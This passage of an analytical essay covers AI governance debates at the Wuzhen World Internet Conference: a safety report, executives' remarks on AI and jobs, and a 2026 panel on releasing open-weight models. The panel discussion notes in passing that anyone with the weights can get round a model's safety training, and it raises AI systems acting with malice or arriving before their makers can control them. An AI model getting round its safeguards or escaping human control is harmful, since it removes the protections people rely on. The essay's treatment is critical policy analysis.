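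The report and the initiative differ even more on enforcement. The report is not itself binding, but it contains plans for reviews, arbitration and binding conventions. Liu's account of the initiative mentions no reviews, deadlines or penalties.

There is little sign so far that anyone has acted on the 2025 report. The new cooperation organisation in Shanghai is weak evidence of its influence, because the Chinese government had already proposed it in July 2025, as Zeng and colleagues mention. It is also a separate organisation, whereas they wanted a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. The UN had also decided to create its scientific panel and global dialogue before the report came out.

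At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, China promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, as well as AI application centres for regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, according to Xinhua. The report makes similar recommendations on training, but Chinese leaders had been making similar promises for years, so the report probably wasn't the cause.

The committee planned to continue its work in 2026, which was to include identifying the safety risks of the most advanced models and working out how to govern them jointly, according to China Daily. The plan was presented to the committee two days before the report's release, so it reflects the members' intentions, not governments' responses. Zeng was still arguing for governance at the 2026 summit. He said it should cover the whole life of an AI system and that even developing countries with little computing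 power should set up ways to assess risk, Economic Daily reported.

It is too soon to expect much from the Action Initiative, which is only a month old. Shanghai's internet regulator turned the 18 proposals into a single large graphic, 网信上海's *一图读懂｜全球AI如何“开源开放”？* (2026), but this only publicises them. At the summit, the WIC launched a separate programme to support projects on the community with a shared future in cyberspace. Liu says it covers the same five areas as Xi's 2015 proposals, from infrastructure to governance, and will mainly support research, meetings and publications.

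## What executives, researchers and foreign guests have said

The organisers choose who speaks at Wuzhen, so the speeches don't show how common a view is in China. They are better evidence of what people are allowed to say in public, especially when state newspapers print the remarks afterwards. The views expressed on AI vary fairly widely. One researcher from the Chinese developer DeepSeek has warned that AI will shake society to its core, while a colleague of his would like to have AGI tomorrow.

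### Apple and Google in 2017

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, gave a keynote at the 2017 opening ceremony. According to Apple's text of the speech, *Tim Cook's remarks at the 4th World Internet Conference* (Cook, 2017), he said that Apple shared the vision in the conference's theme and spoke of "a common future in cyberspace", which is very close to Xi's formula. He mentioned AI only briefly, saying that he worried less about machines thinking like people than about "people thinking like machines". Fin24 (2017) reported that Google's Sundar Pichai, who gave no keynote, joined a panel on the digital economy in a hall that was largely empty for part of the session.

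Some analysts thought the two men had lent credibility to Beijing's censored version of the internet, according to *Apple, Google at Chinese internet fest shows lure of market* (Chan, 2017). That July, Apple had removed from its Chinese store apps that people use to get round the censorship. Rogier Creemers, a China researcher at Leiden University who attended, was more sympathetic. He said the companies were "between a rock and a hard place", because Chinese law requires them to do things that Western observers dislike.

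Three days later, Cook said that if he based his actions on whether people would criticise him, he would "never do anything" (Marinova, 2017, *'I Believe Strongly in Freedoms.' Tim Cook Responds to Criticism*). This doesn't answer the critics, who objected to what his visit did for the organisers. He echoed their slogan, which probably helped them more than anything he said about AI.

### Frontier models and jobs in 2025

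The Frontier AI Models Forum at Wuzhen on 8 November 2025 covered the most capable AI models. The WIC organised it with 360 Group, and more than 100 people attended, according to China Daily's *Healthy development of frontier AI models explored in Wuzhen* (2025).

Wu Dong, the chief engineer of the CAC, was the speaker closest to government policy. Li Jing (2025) reported in *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* that Wu called AI an irreversible trend and said China would keep prioritizing its development in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. He added that innovation had to go together with responsibility, sound governance and good data. The leaders usually pair development with governance too, but Wu gave more detail on development.

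Lu Wei of the Cyber Security Association of China, who shares a name with the former CAC head, said that strict security "does not constrain innovation — it safeguards it". He cited a government framework on AI safety, updated that September, as a sign that China was moving from reacting to problems to anticipating them. Hu Zhenquan of 360, which hopes to sell AI security to companies, wanted them to use AI to protect AI systems. China Daily lists Zheng Shuiquan, a professor at Renmin University, among the speakers but does not report what he said.

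Almost all the remarks on risk that Li Jing quotes concern cyber security, privacy or reliable infrastructure. The WIC's own safety report, which Zeng Yi helped to present the same day, does discuss threats to human survival. Officials and companies at Wuzhen can evidently discuss frontier AI at length without raising those threats.

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, had been much gloomier the day before, on a panel with the heads of five other technology companies. When he was asked how DeepSeek's open-source approach would help AI progress, RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that he said AI could be a great help in the short term but could threaten jobs in five to ten years, as it became able to do some of people's work. In ten to twenty years, he said, it could take over the rest of people's work, and technology companies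 would then need to act as society's "defender". He was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about what it could do to society.

Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* quotes Chen as saying that people will end up "completely freed from work", which "will actually shake society to its core". Chen also wanted companies to disclose which professions are likely to disappear, according to DigiTimes' *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*. He was answering a question on a panel, though that headline makes his warning sound like DeepSeek policy.

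In *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, the columnist Thorbecke (2025) thought the remarks deserved attention partly because they touched "a topic Beijing has spent years trying to bury". The government did stop publishing youth unemployment figures for several months in 2023, after they reached a record, but it has been fairly open about AI and jobs since Chen spoke. In December 2025 a Beijing arbitrator ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss an employee because AI had taken over the job, and several state media outlets publicised the case, as Stephen G. describes. A month later the labour ministry promised official documents on AI's impact on employment. Nothing suggests that Chen's remarks caused this. Officials probably accept talk of job losses as long as the state appears to be dealing with them.

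### Gao Xi's case for speed

On the afternoon of 3 November 2026, Wang Jian, who chairs the WIC's AI committee, moderated the nearly hour-long "AI Wuzhen Dialogue" on the main forum's stage. His guests were Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek; Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models; Feng Wen, chief architect at the developer MiniMax; and John Higgins, who chairs the International AI Governance Association. The audience laughed when Wang asked the interpreters to say "open artificial intelligence" instead of "Open AI", which sounds like the company OpenAI, according to China Youth Daily's *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (2026). Nobody from OpenAI was on stage. All three developers publish model weights, so the panel discussed how to release models responsibly and hardly considered whether to keep the strongest ones closed.

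Gao said that DeepSeek gives away its best models because it wants AGI sooner. Zhejiang Daily's *三问AI开放共生* (2026) reports him as saying that he would want AGI in one year if it were ten years away, and tomorrow if it were a year away.

In Zhejiang Online's *数智新侠影* (2026), he argues that AGI might bring benefits such as a cure for some cancers, so each year of delay would mean more deaths. He therefore sees companies as racing against time rather than each other. In his view, new methods improve fastest when many people can test and build on them. A company that hides a discovery may stay ahead for a while, but it slows everyone down, including itself in the long run.

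The claim that openness speeds up research is plausible, and Liu had evidence for it. He said academics have plenty of ideas but too little computing power, so they experiment on Qwen's smaller models and publish papers, data and tools that help its developers. Job applicants tell him they used Qwen for their research as students.

The claim that faster is better is much weaker. Anyone who counts the patients a late cure would fail to save should also count the people AGI might harm if it arrived before its makers could control it, but in the published accounts Gao doesn't. According to Guangming Online's *人工智能乌镇对话* (2026), he also admitted that he didn't really know how AI would develop, which seems like a good reason to want more time. His colleague Chen had thought that even a transition of ten to twenty years would be a massive challenge for society, and if Gao got his wish, society might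 have about a year.

Li Qiang had spoken that same morning about keeping technology under human control, and had said that faster innovation calls for tighter restraints. He and Gao don't directly contradict each other, because Li also wants open source and Gao accepts that models are risky. But control takes time, because someone has to test each system, find its faults and fix them before a stronger one arrives. Taken literally, Gao's wish doesn't allow that time. Li did not mention AGI, so his speech doesn't show whether the government shares Gao's urgency. Still, China Youth Daily, which belongs to the Communist Youth League, used the wish as a subheading, so its editors evidently saw nothing improper in it.

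### What a developer can do after a release

When Wang turned to safety, Liu conceded that open models have problems that closed ones don't. Once a developer releases an open model, people copy it widely, so the developer can't recall it or fix every copy. The developer of a closed model can also filter requests, block abusive users and correct faults, while an open model depends on the safe behaviour it learned in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. Liu said anyone with the weights can find ways round this training.

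Gao replied that closed models are dangerous too, and that malice can come from people or from the AI itself whether a model is open or closed. This is true, but it doesn't answer Liu's point, which was about what a developer can still do once something goes wrong. Gao did accept that open release may make the problem bigger. He said colleagues at DeepSeek were working on it by analysing models and limiting some abilities of the ones they release, but hadn't finished this research.

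Limiting a model's abilities is the more promising idea, because a model that never learned to do something dangerous depends less on safeguards. But this could fail if users can train the ability back in, and it is hard to reconcile with giving away one's best models. None of the accounts says which abilities DeepSeek would limit, or whether it would hold back a model it couldn't make safe.

Liu also argued that openness helps safety because outside researchers can examine an open model's inner workings for weaknesses, and defenders can run such models to protect their own networks. The first benefit is real, since outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its developer allows. But when they find a flaw in an open model, the developer can fix it only in the next version, and the old copies stay in use. The second benefit depends on whether defenders or attackers make better use of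 the models, and Liu gave no evidence on that.

Feng discussed control from the customer's side. She said that companies and countries with private data train an open model further to make their own industry model or "sovereign model", and that they think together about how to use it safely. Controlling its own model is a solid advantage for a hospital or ministry that doesn't want to depend on a foreign supplier, but an owner with bad intentions gets the same control.

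She also said users had found capabilities in MiniMax's open video model that its makers had never imagined. She meant this as an example of the benefits of sharing, but it also shows how little a developer may know about a model when releasing it.

### Grades, laws and certificates

Liu made a related point when he criticised proposals to sort models into grades, with restricted access to the strongest, conditional access to the middle group and no limits on the weakest. He thought that people probably underestimate today's models, and that in a few years better post-training may unlock abilities nobody has noticed. A model released as harmless could then belong in a higher grade, but nobody could recall it. He therefore looked for solutions outside the model, in laws, industry rules and infrastructure.

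The weakness Liu describes is real, but it isn't a reason for looser limits. If developers tend to underestimate their models and cannot recall them, they should leave a wider margin of safety before release. Laws would help against people who misuse a model, provided the police can find them. A law on what companies may release would still require grading models by how dangerous they are. Liu also has an interest here, since his employer has released over 470 Qwen models and grading would restrict the strongest models first.

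His doubts also conflict somewhat with official practice. Hu Naying, of the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told Science and Technology Daily at the summit that China supervises systems by category and grade and controls risks throughout a system's life. She may have meant grading by use rather than by raw capability, in which case both could be right.

Higgins was the only panellist who wasn't there with a model of his own to promote. A friend of his who chairs a bank worries about using open-source AI there because the bank sometimes can't find out where a model came from. Higgins didn't think open models were less safe in general, according to Xinhua's *从这场乌镇对话，读懂构建AI开源生态关键词* (2026), but he said that hospitals, railways and carmakers need trust based on evidence. He proposed shared evaluations and a certification system that works across borders.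 He said developers might find this slow and frustrating, but society has to be able to trust what they deliver.

This is the most practical of the panel's proposals, and it would suit the banker quite well. It would do less about deliberate misuse, because criminals wouldn't seek certification. It also fits badly with the retraining that Feng praised, since certifying the original model gives little assurance about altered versions. Certifiers would have to test those too, at least in hospitals and on railways, and someone would have to pay for the tests. Neither Gao nor Liu appears to have said whether his company would delay a release until a foreign body had tested the model.

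### The speeches of 2026

Some of the most prominent advocates of openness in 2026 came from organizations that founded the WIC. Joe Tsai and Liu work for Alibaba, Wang Jian directs Zhejiang Lab, and John Hoffman chairs the GSMA. These ties don't make them wrong, but their agreement is not independent support for the conference's theme.

Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, told the opening ceremony that only open source can spread AI widely, and that only wide use can create a lasting and inclusive age of AI. Yicai's *蔡崇信最新发声* (2026) reported that he called this a consensus and said Qwen models had over four billion downloads. He also said that open source keeps AI from belonging to a few technological powers and is especially valuable for less widely spoken languages and developing countries, according to ifeng's *蔡崇信：AI只有开源开放，才能普惠普及* (2026).

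In Uganda, Ernest Mwebaze used the open model Qwen to build an AI system that gives farmers advice in local languages. He chose Qwen partly for its cost and its handling of those languages, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Gao, however, traced his own excitement about AI to a closed product, ChatGPT, which he first talked to in early 2023.

Hoffman wanted a future that is "open by default, trusted by design, and inclusive by nature". *从"系好安全带"到"以人为本"，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (赵, 2026) reports that he also warned that AI gives fraudsters advanced tools. Fraud is a natural concern for the mobile operators he represents because their networks carry many of the scams.

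Xinhua's English coverage quoted one line from Nii Quaynor, a Ghanaian internet pioneer: "Openness is strength, not weakness." 赵 also includes his argument that privacy, security and lawful secrecy sometimes justify limits on openness, but that the limits must be legitimate, proportionate and transparent. As a standard for model releases, this is more careful than Tsai's position. It would also be awkward for the hosts if applied to China's internet filters, though Quaynor doesn't seem to have made that connection.

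Xinhua's English report left out even more of what the UN's Li Junhua said. In 赵's Chinese account, he called for strong multistakeholder governance of the internet and for the protection of human rights, neither of which appears in Xinhua's. These are standard UN phrases and he probably didn't intend them as a rebuke, though Beijing favours a different model of governance. The full text of his speech to the previous year's summit is available in *Opening Ceremony 2025 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit* (Li Junhua, 2025). It calls for cooperation among "all stakeholders" and doesn't mention AI.

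Coverage of Yolanda Díaz, who is also Spain's labour minister, varied the most. In English, Xinhua quoted her praise of the summit as "a way of common governance" and her wish for open-source and inclusive AI. The Spanish outlet Qué!'s *La vicepresidenta carga contra los 'tecnooligarcas' y pide regular la IA* (2026) led with her attack on "techno-oligarchs" who control algorithms and markets, and her demand for regulation. *Yolanda Díaz se reúne con la ministra de Trabajo de China* (Montoya, 2026) reports that she met China's labour minister just before the summit to promote AI rules that protect workers.

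*西班牙第二副首相为何在乌镇峰会提到"通宝"？* (2026), from the state-run China News Service, reported the criticism by Spain's second deputy prime minister at length. She built her speech on a story by Mao Dun, a novelist born in Wuzhen, in which a family raises a fine crop of silkworms but ends up deeper in debt because the price of cocoons collapses. She said that data labellers, content moderators and delivery riders are in that position today, while a few technology oligarchs gather power that nobody has held before.

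Chinese editors had little reason to cut this. At the same ceremony, Li Qiang complained about algorithms that trap workers, and many readers would have thought first of American billionaires. Editors would have had more reason to cut criticism of Chinese censorship or the draft export controls, and none appears in the coverage. Guests may have avoided those subjects, or reporters may have left them out. The foreign experts in Science and Technology Daily's round-up were mostly complimentary. Nicaragua's telecoms regulator praised the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and a fellow at Stanford University recommended China's step-by-step rule-making to other countries.
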